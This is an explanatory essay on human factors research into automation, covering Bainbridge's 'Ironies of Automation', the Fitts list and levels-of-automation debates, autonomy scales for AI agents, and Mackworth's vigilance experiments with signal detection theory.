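# Human factors research on automation and what it tells us about working with AI

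## Automation and the tasks it leaves to people

Human factors research, also called ergonomics or engineering psychology, is the study of how people work with machines and how to design machines, jobs and training so that the work goes well. Much of it concerns automation, which is any machine that carries out a function a person did or could do, whether sensing, analysing, deciding or acting. Examples include an autopilot and an alarm that monitors a pressure gauge.

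The field grew out of practical problems in the 1940s. Radar operators missed echoes during long watches, and trained pilots worked the wrong controls. In 1947 the psychologists Paul Fitts and R. E. Jones analysed 460 of these "pilot error" experiences. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, describe the new thinking of those years as a break with behaviourism: people no longer had to adapt to existing machines, because engineers could change the machines. By the 1960s psychologists were studying similar questions in steelworks, bakeries and paper mills, where processes are slow and hard to observe as a whole. Bainbridge (1974), in *Analysis of verbal protocols from a process control task*, reports that in one mill a change at the start of the line appeared in the finished paper four minutes later and fifty yards away.

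Automation changed people's work in these places. De Winter and Hancock, in *Why human factors science is demonstrably necessary*, describe this as a shift from direct controller to monitor. The new job is usually called supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for an automatic system, watches it and steps in when necessary. How well the person does this depends partly on workload, the demand a task places on a person's limited mental capacity. It also depends on situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley divided into three levels: perceiving what is going on, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. For example, a plant operator perceives that the level in a tank is falling, understands that the cause is a leak and not ordinary use, and anticipates that the pump will soon run dry. An operator can easily notice the falling level without realizing that there is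 a leak.

Nearly all the older research concerns machines that do one fixed task. A general-purpose AI assistant, by contrast, takes open-ended requests. It is built on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce text. An AI agent is a general-purpose AI system that uses tools to carry out many steps with little human input, for example by running commands on a computer. Someone who gives an agent a job in the morning and reviews the result at noon is doing supervisory control.

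### The operator's leftover job

The best-known account of what goes wrong in supervisory control is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper by the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. It is mainly about process plants, with some examples from the cockpit, but readers have applied its argument much more widely. Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) argues that the original warnings still apply to AI.

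Bainbridge uses "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is the opposite of what one would expect. The designer regards the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, and automates to remove the operator. But designers also make mistakes, which can be a major source of operating problems. Bainbridge had no figures for this, and wrote that people who had collected them were reluctant to publish because the numbers were hard to interpret. Designers can also automate only what they can work out how to automate, which leaves the operator with what may be an arbitrary collection of tasks with little thought behind it. In a typical plant, normal running and shut-down might be automatic while start-up and anything abnormal stay manual. The human contribution may therefore become more crucial as control systems become more advanced.

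Hollnagel and Dekker identify an assumption that Bainbridge did not address explicitly, that a machine can take over a task without changing anything around it. They call this the substitution principle. It holds only if the parts of a system do not interact, and most of Bainbridge's examples can be read as cases where they do.

The operator's remaining job is to monitor the automation and, if it stops working, to take over or get someone who can.

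### Taking over

An operator who takes over from an automatic system needs manual skill. Earlier studies had shown that an experienced operator can move a process smoothly from one steady level to another with very few control actions, while a beginner's output swings back and forth around the target. The experienced operator knows how the plant will respond and can act without waiting for feedback, but the beginner has to act, wait to see the effect and then correct.

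Bainbridge worried that physical skills fade without use, particularly the fine judgement of how much to adjust the controls and when. A former expert who has spent a long time watching an automatic controller may be a beginner again, and may set the process oscillating when taking over. The operator then has trouble telling whether the oscillation comes from a fault in the plant or from their own corrections, and trying to stop it adds to their workload. Because this happens when something is already wrong with the plant, the operator needs to be more skilled and less busy than usual.

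Bainbridge had data for only part of that argument, from studies that compared beginners with experts. The claim that experts turn back into beginners depends on skills decaying. Bainbridge gave no reference for that decay, but later researchers measured it in pilots.

An operator who meets an unfamiliar fault also has to work out what to do, which takes long-term knowledge of how the plant behaves. People retrieve knowledge well if they use it often. Bainbridge illustrated this by asking readers to think of a school subject they had once passed an exam in and not thought about since. Operators also develop knowledge of a plant only by using it and getting feedback on whether their ideas worked, so classroom theory without practice mostly does not stick. The first automated plants were monitored by former manual operators. In 1983, Bainbridge reported some concern that these plants relied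 on skills that the next generation of operators would never acquire.

The third requirement is an up-to-date picture of the process, and Bainbridge could draw on her own research here. In her 1974 study, experienced operators and university students divided electricity among five simulated steel furnaces while thinking aloud. The furnaces had a limit of 50 megawatts for each half-hour period, with heavy financial penalties for exceeding it. Each furnace went through stages that needed a lot of power, a little or none. When consumption ran too high, beginners simply cut the power. Experienced operators first checked whether a furnace was about to enter a stage that would lower consumption anyway, in which case cutting the power would disturb the steelmaking needlessly.

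They could do this because they used quiet moments to check each furnace, noting its current stage, its next stage and how the change would affect the total. They often worked from memory of these checks without looking at the display again. Their memory was fallible, and an operator who had planned an action for a coming stage change sometimes carried it out after another change had made it unnecessary. But irrelevant interruptions did little harm. An operator could say how many sugars he took in his tea and then pick up where he had left off.

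Operators' working knowledge of a process consists mostly of predictions and partly made decisions, which take time to build up. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system has not had this time to prepare, and must either act on minimal information or wait.

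This is probably the most original part of the paper, but the furnace study does not test it, because everyone in that study was in control throughout and nobody had to take over. The ordinary measures of control behaviour also differed little between the experienced operators and the students. Operators made only nine or ten control actions an hour, which left little to measure, so Bainbridge turned to recordings of what people said. The recordings are good evidence of how experts think, but weaker evidence that thinking this way produces better control.

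### Watching

Having an operator only watch, and call a supervisor if something looks wrong, does not remove these difficulties. The supervisor may be out of practice too, and people are poor at watching for things that rarely happen. Bainbridge cited psychologist Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments for the claim that nobody can keep watching effectively for such events beyond about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect them, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm is broken. Plants sometimes made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without taking in what they are.

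Bainbridge thought another problem was more serious. The operator has to check that the computer is doing the job properly, even though the computer was installed because it does the job better than the operator. Bainbridge wrote that the "human monitor has been given an impossible task." If the computer considers more factors than a person can, and does so faster and by more exact criteria, no person can follow its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, using the same judgement that the designer thought inadequate.

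That argument is not based on an experiment, and "impossible" seems too strong as a general rule, because some results are much easier to check than to produce. An operator may not know how a controller chose its valve settings but can still see that the temperature is where it should be. The argument holds when a bad decision looks much like a good one until it is too late to correct it.

Her evidence on morale was weaker. She knew of one automated plant where operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present. She also cited a preliminary study by Ekkers and colleagues, which found that operators reported less stress and better health where the process was controllable and the information about it was coherent. These findings were correlations, but they fit her description of monitoring as a very boring job that carries great responsibility and gives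 operators no chance to acquire the abilities it demands.

### Remedies

Bainbridge's advice on takeover depends on how fast things go wrong and whether the process can safely stop. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. Some processes, such as flying an aircraft, have to be stabilised instead. A failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. With slower failures, operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they can carry them out without thinking.

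She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, so that the person monitoring them would notice. A controller that corrects for a developing fault also hides it, because the readings stay normal until the controller can no longer compensate. "Graceful degradation", where performance worsens little by little, is a drawback in a machine that somebody has to supervise, though engineers often admire it. She also suggested that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by a method and at a pace that people can follow, even if that is less efficient.

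Bainbridge suggested that operators could keep their skills by controlling the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. "If this suggestion is laughable," she wrote, they must have simulator practice. A crude simulator is enough to teach the basic behaviour of a process, but fast and accurate reactions need a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies for solving problems. Bainbridge thought written procedures were a poor substitute because they cannot cover every case, and she found it odd to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to use their own judgment.

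Her last irony, which follows from this, is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. Operators get plenty of practice during ordinary work when alarms are frequent, but none when the automation almost never needs help. Companies have a commercial incentive to spend little on training, because it brings in no revenue. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration observed that pilots in many cases taught themselves to use their automation during ordinary flights.

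Her alternative was to keep the person in control and have the computer help. There were more experiments to draw on here, and they did not all point the same way:

- Ephrath and Young found that people did better by hand when they had a single thing to control, and better with an autopilot in the busy setting of a cockpit simulator.
- In a study that Ephrath reported in 1980, computer help made performance worse. The operators made the decisions anyway, and checking the computer was extra work.
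- Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but more when the aircraft itself had an emergency.

Bainbridge concluded from this that help is best saved for periods of high workload. Chu and Rouse had tried a similar approach, in which a computer took over decisions when one task was waiting if the person was controlling by hand, or when three were waiting if the autopilot was on. The person must also know which tasks the computer has taken over. Otherwise, as in a human team without clear roles, it will be unclear who is responsible for what.

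*To automate or not to automate* (2023) proposes a more drastic approach, the "cliff-edge" principle, which calls for restraining automation until it can take over the task completely. This would eliminate the leftover job, but it would also mean forgoing any benefits of partial automation in the meantime.

### Which claims later work tested

In *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, Barry Strauch (2017) looks back at Bainbridge's paper in what he calls a tribute. Strauch investigated accidents for the US National Transportation Safety Board, and most of his evidence consists of accidents, including several he had helped investigate.

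Some accidents closely match Bainbridge's descriptions. On one cruise ship, the captain and his deputy entered the wrong sea state into the automatic steering system, saw the ship wander, raised the system's steering limit to silence the alarms, and left the bridge. The second mate, who didn't know about these settings, found the ship turning more and more sharply, switched to manual and steered it into growing oscillations. The ship heeled to 24 degrees and 298 people were injured. An accident more than twenty years earlier, involving a Boeing 747SP, was very nearly the hidden failure Bainbridge described. The aircraft lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet, and its autopilot held the course with larger and larger corrections until it reached its limit and disengaged. The aircraft then went into a spiral dive from which the crew only just recovered.

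When a pipeline burst in Michigan in 2010, the control-room staff misread the alarms for more than 17 hours and restarted the pumps twice. They called their supervisors, who agreed with their wrong diagnosis.

Cases like these show that the ironies can happen, but they are much weaker evidence of why or how often. The mate's steering made the ship's turns worse, and the investigators listed the captains' settings and poor training on the navigation system as contributing causes. But nothing in Strauch's account suggests that the mate had once steered well and lost the skill. The cases are also a skewed sample, because crews who take over successfully do not usually become the subject of an accident report. Baxter and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found the ironies persisting in all three domains they reviewed, but conceded that relying on published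 cases made it difficult to say how widespread the problems were.

Strauch reports few experiments, and they bear on two of the claims, those about monitoring and takeover. On monitoring, Wickens and Kessel found, before Bainbridge's paper appeared, that people detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they watched automation control it. Later driving-simulator studies tested takeover. Larsson and colleagues found that when another vehicle cut in unexpectedly, drivers of highly automated cars, even those experienced with the technology, took considerably longer to brake than drivers in manual control. Strand and colleagues found that drivers responded more slowly to a car braking suddenly ahead as the level of automation rose.

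Strauch supports the rest of Bainbridge's argument with accidents or only with her own reasoning. He cites research on the loss of manual flying skill but doesn't give its results. He reports no experiments on whether people who monitor automation lose the knowledge they need to diagnose problems, or on whether operators of the most reliable systems need the most training.

He does report that accidents have become rarer. In 1983, two or three major airline accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States. When he wrote, the country's most recent fatal accident to a commercial jet had been in 2013. He credits better equipment, procedures, oversight and training, and some of that equipment is itself automation, such as the systems that warn pilots of high ground ahead. This is consistent with Bainbridge's argument. She wrote about the job that remains for the operator, which can get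 harder even while accidents become rarer, and she never claimed that automation makes a system more dangerous overall.

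## Dividing work between people and machines: the Fitts report of 1951

Bainbridge complained that designers leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks. Thirty-two years earlier, a group of psychologists had tried to give designers a better way to choose. The Air Navigation Development Board, which was planning the future of American air traffic control, had paid for research on the people who would work in it. Ten psychologists spent the summer of 1950 visiting control centres, talking to pilots and engineers, and collecting the opinions of sixty controllers. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) proposed studies of displays, voice communication and airport lighting, among other things. But they gave priority to the question of which functions people should perform and which machines should perform,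 and noted that anyone who decides to build a piece of equipment has already assumed an answer.

The Fitts report described four possible systems: a fully automatic one with no operators, an automatic one that people monitored, a semi-automatic one in which people performed a few critical functions, and one in which people made most of the decisions with the help of better displays and computers.

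### The list

To help decide which tasks to give to people and which to machines, the Fitts report listed eleven things that one or the other did better. Later writers call this the Fitts list, or MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

| People surpass machines at | Machines surpass people at |
|---|---|
| detecting very faint light or sound | responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
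| perceiving patterns of light or sound | repetitive, routine tasks |
| improvising and using flexible procedures | storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant facts when needed | deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| inductive reasoning | doing many different things at once |
| judgment | |

Some entries are as brief as "Ability to exercise judgment", but the chapter gives reasons for them. People can recognise their own cars in any light, from any angle and under any amount of dust, which no instrument could do in 1951. In experiments, pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented took about a second and a half to begin levelling the aircraft once they could see their instruments. An autopilot would have been much quicker. The chapter acknowledges that some of its answers were little better than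 informed opinion and warns that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future."

In the same chapter, Fitts and colleagues anticipated Bainbridge's warnings about monitoring, takeover and the loss of manual skill. They concluded that machines should monitor people. For example, equipment should make it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. Railways had long worked this way, with people moving the trains and mostly automatic equipment guarding against collisions. Fitts and colleagues still wanted researchers to test their claim about monitoring, and the foreword included a warning that not everyone would accept it.

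Engineers have since built machines with most of the abilities that the left-hand column reserved for people. Light detectors became more sensitive than the eye without AI. But AI has made the entry on patterns out of date, since programs now recognise faces and speech under changing conditions, the ability that the dusty car illustrated. The entry on induction is out of date too. In the report, induction meant forming new principles from masses of data, and machine learning is a set of methods for finding general rules in data. As for memory, a general-purpose AI assistant can draw on more facts than any person and usually finds the relevant one, though it sometimes states a false one just as fluently.

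Judgment and improvisation are harder to score because the report's entries for them are vague. The Fitts report defined judgment as using similar past cases to deal with a new one, and said nobody had yet built a machine that could do this. That claim no longer holds, because language models do it across many subjects, whether or not they do it better than people in a particular case. The report also argued that a machine attempts only as many kinds of solution as its designer planned, and illustrated human flexibility by asking readers to think of all the ways they could have written that same paragraph. A language model can also rewrite the paragraph in many ways, and an AI agent whose command fails can try another that no designer foresaw. People probably keep their advantage where improvising requires manual work as well as ideas, such as tracing a leak through an unfamiliar building.

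Meanwhile, some of the right-hand column has become less true, at least of language models. They may answer the same question differently each time, and they can make mistakes in long multiplication unless they run a program to do it. In 1963 the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan reduced the list to one contrast, that people are flexible but inconsistent while machines are consistent but inflexible. A general-purpose AI assistant fits his description of people better than his description of machines.

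### Ten levels and four stages

The Fitts list assigns each function entirely to people or entirely to machines. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) found this too crude in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which is about remote-controlled undersea vehicles with mechanical arms. In one system then under development at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, an operator could program an arm to unscrew a nut and put it in a box, start the program with a single button, and take back control by pulling on the control stick. Calling that job either human or automatic would be misleading.

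Their answer was a scale of ten levels. In the wording that later authors usually follow, the computer:

1. offers no help, so the person makes every decision and carries it out
2. offers a complete set of options
3. narrows the options to a few
4. suggests one
5. carries out its suggestion if the person approves
6. gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then acts
7. acts, and always informs the person afterwards
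8. acts, and informs the person only if asked
9. acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for it
10. decides everything and acts, ignoring the person

The steps between levels are not equal. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how far the computer narrows the choice, and levels 7 to 9 in what it reports to the operator afterwards. If a distracted operator does not respond, the computer waits at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

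The scale also covers only decisions and the actions that follow from them, so it can't describe a machine that gathers or interprets information but leaves the decision to a person. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level of automation, from low to high.

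A hospital's "smart" infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a vein at a set rate, shows how this works:

- **Acquiring information: partly automated.** Sensors measure the pressure in the line and detect air bubbles, but a nurse has to observe the patient.
- **Analysing it: partly automated.** The pump compares the programmed dose with stored limits for that drug, and treats rising pressure as a sign of a blockage. Clinicians work out what is wrong with the patient.
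- **Choosing an action: mostly manual.** Clinicians choose the drug and the dose, though the pump may refuse a dose above a fixed limit.
- **Carrying it out: highly automated.** A motor delivers the drug for hours without anyone touching it.

An insulin system that measures a patient's glucose and sets the dose itself may use a similar pump, but it is highly automated at all four stages. A single number for each system's level of automation would not show which stages differ. Sometimes no single number is possible. For example, nobody can say whether a system that makes the whole diagnosis and leaves treatment to the doctor is more or less automated than one that suggests treatments without making a diagnosis.

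Levels of automation soon appeared in official guidance. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, includes a table that lists them from high to low.

### The case against substitution

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, argued that refining such methods would not help, because they all rest on the substitution principle, which Bainbridge's examples had already put in doubt. In their view, the real effects of automation are qualitative, because it transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Using a computer's strength to make up for a human weakness also creates new strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones. They wanted designers to ask how to make people and automation "get along together" instead of asking who does what.

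A good example is a 1996 study of heart surgery by Cook and Woods, which Hollnagel and Dekker retell. Anaesthetic teams had received new equipment for monitoring patients on a heart-lung machine. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, they had to set it up before every operation. Technicians plugged in the cables, labelled each channel, zeroed the sensors, assigned the channels to a window with a fixed scale and displayed that window. The teams came to call the result the "normal" screen, although somebody had to build it again each time. This job did not exist until the equipment arrived, so a designer who had compared people and machines at monitoring blood pressure would not have found it on either side of the list.

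Hollnagel and Dekker also object to the attitude behind the list, but they support this with a misattributed quotation. They quote Fitts as saying that "we have hardly attempted to improve the worker himself", and take this as evidence that he saw people as the part that needed fixing. The sentence comes from an early nineteenth-century textbook on mechanics, which Morris Viteles, the chairman of the committee behind the report, quoted in its foreword. Viteles used it to illustrate an outlook that psychologists were moving away from, and went on to endorse the principle that machines should be made for people. He also warned against relying exclusively on a "machine" model of human behaviour. This charge against Fitts is therefore weak, but the argument against the method does not depend on it.

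The list has stayed in use despite the criticism. Older and colleagues reported in 1997 that it and its variants were still the most widely used technique for allocating functions. Its defenders say that it lasted because it is short, easy to understand and mostly right about what gets automated, since engineers hand over a function when a machine does it better. More elaborate methods often need complicated calculations and apply only to narrow problems. Engineers can't use theories about how people and machines complement each other to decide whether to automate a particular function.

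That last point is fair, since somebody has to decide. But these defenders treat the list as a theory that explains past decisions, not as a guide to new ones, so they do not defend the use that Dekker and Woods criticized. A list can describe well what engineers have automated and still be a poor way to choose what to automate next. In 1962, Fitts himself called the attempt to make a list trivial and somewhat misleading.

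Parasuraman and his co-authors had given a better reply two years before the attack. They accepted that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and argued that designers should therefore choose its type and level with care. On this view, levels describe the designer's options, and researchers then have to find out how each one changes the person's work. Whether those changes can be predicted from the level is an empirical question.

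### Do levels help a designer?

David Kaber opened an exchange about the evidence in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. He had helped build one of the scales, with Endsley, in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), where intermediate levels were meant to keep the operator involved. Kaber conceded that experiments on levels had given inconsistent results, but he wanted to keep the approach and refine it. Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that it might be time to abandon the approach.

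Jamieson and Skraaning had spent years running realistic simulator studies of process control, and had found models of this kind of little use for predicting how operators perform. One of their complaints was the lack of data on how well people perform particular tasks. Fitts and his co-authors had called for research to measure this in 1951. In 1985 Price found that methods for allocating functions still depended on large quantities of such data, which did not exist and "probably never will". Jamieson and Skraaning thought Price had been right.

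Jamieson and Skraaning also doubted the data that did exist. A meta-analysis had pooled 18 experiments and found that the degree of automation had consistent effects on performance. But only four of the 18 used anyone other than students, and in one of those four, military personnel did tasks outside their expertise. When Jamieson and Skraaning compared these four with their own experiment on licensed nuclear operators, they saw little sign of a consistent pattern. This is a good reason not to extend results from students to control rooms, but it is weaker evidence that the degree of automation has no effect there. Most of the figures in their comparison are zeros, which mean that a study found no statistically significant difference. Small experiments can easily miss a difference that exists.

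Their examples from industry are harder to answer. Several airlines wrote policies that defined levels of cockpit automation as a simple hierarchy, but concluded after some experience with them that no such hierarchy existed. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management system independently, so the airlines changed their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation. At a workshop for petroleum engineers in 2014, Clinton Chapman of the drilling company Schlumberger said that a technical group had gone over the level scales in five or six meetings. He asked whether anyone in the room found them useful, and nobody did.

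Jamieson and Skraaning had also found that research on levels of automation gave them no useful guidance on two design questions. When they worked on plans for highly automated nuclear plants, they had to ask whether operators should deal with many separate automated agents or with a single one that spoke for the rest, and whether one member of the crew should talk to the automation or all of them.

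Jamieson and Skraaning report that Kaber defended levels of automation as handy and as the best thing the field has to offer designers, and argued that nobody should discard them without a replacement. He also pointed out that the car industry had adopted a level scale, and he expected finer-grained models to predict better. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, took a similar position, arguing that both simpler and more elaborate versions could meet some of Kaber's own concerns about usefulness in design. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the approach had had 65 years to mature, and that the lack of a replacement does not make a poor predictor any better.

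The airlines' experience is evidence against a single scale, but much weaker evidence against rating each function or stage separately. Jamieson and Skraaning allow that researchers could do this, but object that with enough separate ratings, every system becomes a case of its own, and researchers lose the general predictions that were supposed to help designers. That seems right, and it means levels have a smaller role than Kaber wanted. They give designers a vocabulary for describing what a machine does, but the predictions have to come from experiments.

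### Scales for AI agents

In 2025 and 2026 researchers began to build similar scales for AI agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator, who directs the agent's actions. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who plans and works alongside the agent and can take over at any point. At level 3 the user is a consultant, who provides expertise and preferences when asked, while the agent leads the work. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it gets stuck or reaches a risky step. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch but cannot otherwise intervene.

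*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, compares these levels with an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, which ranks the role of the AI. The two scales share some terms, such as "consultant", which can easily cause confusion. Morris and colleagues use it for an AI that the person in the lead calls on when needed, while Feng and colleagues use it for the user when the agent leads.

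*An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) ranks the authority that people and AI hold in a software project. It defines five levels based on four dimensions of authority and matches each level to a range on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

The airlines' objection applies to all of these. A coding agent might read any file without asking, request permission before deleting one, and have no means of sending email. Feng and colleagues let users set when the agent must ask, so two agents at level 4 may ask about very different things. On the 1978 scale, one such agent is at level 5 for the risky steps and perhaps at level 7 or 8 for everything else. The software scale reduces four dimensions to one level, which loses the information a designer would need to tell such cases apart.

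The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, already adopts the five user roles and calls for stricter controls at higher levels. That is sensible if everything else is equal, but it often isn't. A level 2 agent with access to a company's bank account could do far more damage than Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft and is one of Feng and colleagues' examples of level 5.

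The substitution critique applies less directly to a scale of user roles, because such a scale starts from the job that remains for the person, which is what Dekker and Woods wanted designers to consider. Feng and colleagues also list open questions for each level, several of them about how the agent changes that job. At level 2 they ask what would let a user take over smoothly, and at level 4 how to prevent "user disengagement and meaningless approvals". Users at level 4 count as approvers whether or not they read each command before clicking "yes", but only those who read it are likely to stop a bad one.

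## Watching for rare events: Mackworth's clock test

Bainbridge took her half-hour limit on watching from research that began with wartime radar patrols. British aircrews flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, searching for German submarines, which appeared on the radar screen as small blips. The observers were extensively trained and had good reason to stay alert, but the longer they watched, the more blips they missed. Noyes notes that radar operators had been working eight-hour shifts. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review of theories in the field, Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why observers were missing blips.

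### The clock

Mackworth built a simplified version of the job. A black pointer moved around a blank clock face, 0.3 inches every second. Occasionally it jumped 0.6 inches instead, and the person watching had to press a key (See, 2014, *Vigilance*). *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev) gives the rate as 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, or one movement in a hundred. People could see the double jump clearly if someone alerted them to it.

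*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a 1993 chapter from the US National Research Council, reports that detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour of a two-hour watch and then declined more slowly. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals during a continuous watch the vigilance decrement. In later experiments, the drop was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. A loss of that size matters a great deal to a convoy, but detection does not collapse, so Bainbridge's half-hour limit was too strict.

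Mackworth also varied the conditions. People who rested for half an hour after their first half-hour on watch recovered fully. Feedback on their performance reduced the decline, as did amphetamines in the short term. In another version, people watched the clock while waiting for a telephone message. Waiting made them worse overall, but they improved sharply when the message came, an hour into the watch.

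The call telling them to try harder probably helped more as an interruption than as encouragement. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, treat it as an interruption, and report that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. They also report that it didn't help to warn people that more signals would come while an aircraft on a second display crossed a "danger zone".

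### Sensitivity and willingness to report

A watcher who misses a signal may have failed to see it, or may have seen something and decided it wasn't worth reporting. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. In this theory, every event produces some evidence in the observer's mind. Ordinary events usually produce less evidence than signals do, but the two ranges overlap. The observer reports a signal whenever the evidence passes a threshold, called the criterion.

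Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. A stricter criterion leaves that distance alone, but it reduces both hits (signals correctly reported) and false alarms (ordinary events reported as signals). Researchers calculate both measures by converting each rate to a *z*-score, its position on a standard bell curve:

- *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)
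- *c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

Here *c* is the criterion. Zero is neutral, and positive values mean that the observer is reluctant to report. Suppose that a watcher's hits fall from 80% to 65% during a shift, while false alarms fall from 5% to 2%:

| | *z* for hits | *z* for false alarms | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Criterion (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of shift | 0.84 | −1.64 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
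| End of shift | 0.39 | −2.05 | 2.4 | 0.8 |

The watcher now misses 35% of signals instead of 20%, almost entirely because the criterion for reporting a signal has become stricter. The watcher can still tell signals from ordinary events almost as well as before.

Becoming stricter may even be sensible. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, gives the standard formula for the best criterion, expressed as how many times likelier the evidence should be under a signal than under an ordinary event before the observer reports it:

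best ratio = (probability of no signal ÷ probability of a signal) × (value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)

If one event in a hundred is a signal and all the outcomes matter equally, the observer should report a signal only when the evidence is at least 99 times as likely to come from a signal as from a non-signal. If hits and misses matter 99 times as much as false alarms and correct rejections, that ratio falls to 1. An observer who has learned that signals are rare may therefore become too strict for an employer who cares mostly about misses.

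Psychologists have disagreed since 1963 about whether sensitivity or the criterion changes during a watch. That year Broadbent and Gregory found that the criterion became stricter but sensitivity did not fall, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor, who used a clock hand that occasionally paused, found that sensitivity fell. In 1979 Parasuraman proposed a way to reconcile such results. In one of his experiments, people listened either for a tone hidden in a burst of noise or for a tone slightly louder than usual. Sensitivity fell only when people were listening for the louder tone, which required comparing each sound with one they remembered, and the sounds came every two seconds instead of every four. The criterion became stricter in every condition.

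In a 1995 meta-analysis, See and colleagues found losses of sensitivity in a much wider range of tasks. But some of these losses may be artefacts. If false alarms are so rare at the start that they can hardly fall, a stricter criterion shows up only as fewer hits, which looks like lower sensitivity. If false alarms in the example above had stayed at 2%, the same drop in hits would have lowered *d′* from 2.9 to 2.4.

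Thomson and colleagues tested this by asking people to spot words for four-legged animals. For one group they included words for other creatures, which were easier to mistake for targets and so produced more false alarms. When they compared responses to the targets with responses to these lures alone, the loss of sensitivity disappeared and the stricter criterion remained. Other researchers criticised their methods and arguments. Klein and Feltmate accept that artefacts are a real problem but don't think they justify dismissing losses of sensitivity in every kind of watch.

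### Why watching gets worse

In one group of explanations, detection declines because a monotonous task provides too little stimulation to maintain arousal, the body's general level of alertness. Gawron lists supporting evidence: people detect less when physiological recordings show lower arousal, and they do better with stimulants, with loud noise, or under threat of an electric shock. However, performance declines more in newly trained operators than in experienced ones, even though the new operators seem more aroused and motivated.

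Helton and Russell (2015) contrast this "under-load" account with an "over-load" account, in which watching uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them. The best-known case for the over-load account is *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008). It draws on studies of task type, perceived workload, brain measures and stress to argue against the common view that watching is undemanding.

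The National Research Council's chapter already contained much of the evidence that keeping watch is effortful and stressful. On a standard workload questionnaire, people generally rated watching as more demanding than mental arithmetic or grammatical reasoning, and the ratings rose when signals were harder to see. The stress hormones adrenaline and noradrenaline rose during a three-hour watch, as they did during a busy task with buttons, levers and pedals. In one experiment, reported fatigue rose by 120% in 40 minutes.

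These results are good evidence that watching is not restful, but weaker evidence that a limited resource runs out, since people can find a task frustrating because it is boring. See, who thinks the resource account has the broadest support, concedes that the physical basis of the resource is unclear, although changes in blood flow in the brain accompany the decline. The effect of Mackworth's telephone call is also hard to explain with this account, because a short message cannot give an exhausted person much rest, though it might persuade them to use whatever resource they have left.

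A third possibility is that people's attention wanders. In a study by Donald and Donald, 42 professional security-camera operators watched 90 minutes of video from diamond-processing plants. About 23% lost concentration in the first half-hour, 60% in the second and 50% in the third. A daydreaming observer produces neither hits nor false alarms, which can look like a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity in the standard calculation.

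Newer statistical methods can estimate lapses of attention separately, by examining how often people miss even strong signals. Klein and Feltmate describe one such analysis that found all three changes: more lapses, lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion. When researchers applied the method to a large earlier study that had seemed to show falling sensitivity, they found evidence of lapses instead. These methods help identify what changes during a watch, but not why, since boredom and tiredness might both cause lapses.

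The clearest explanation for the stricter criterion is that people's expectations change. Training usually includes many signals, so people begin by expecting too many and reporting too often. Craig analysed 30 published studies and found that people's rate of reporting tended to fall towards the true rate of signals. People may then become stricter still, because reporting fewer signals leads them to believe that there are fewer.

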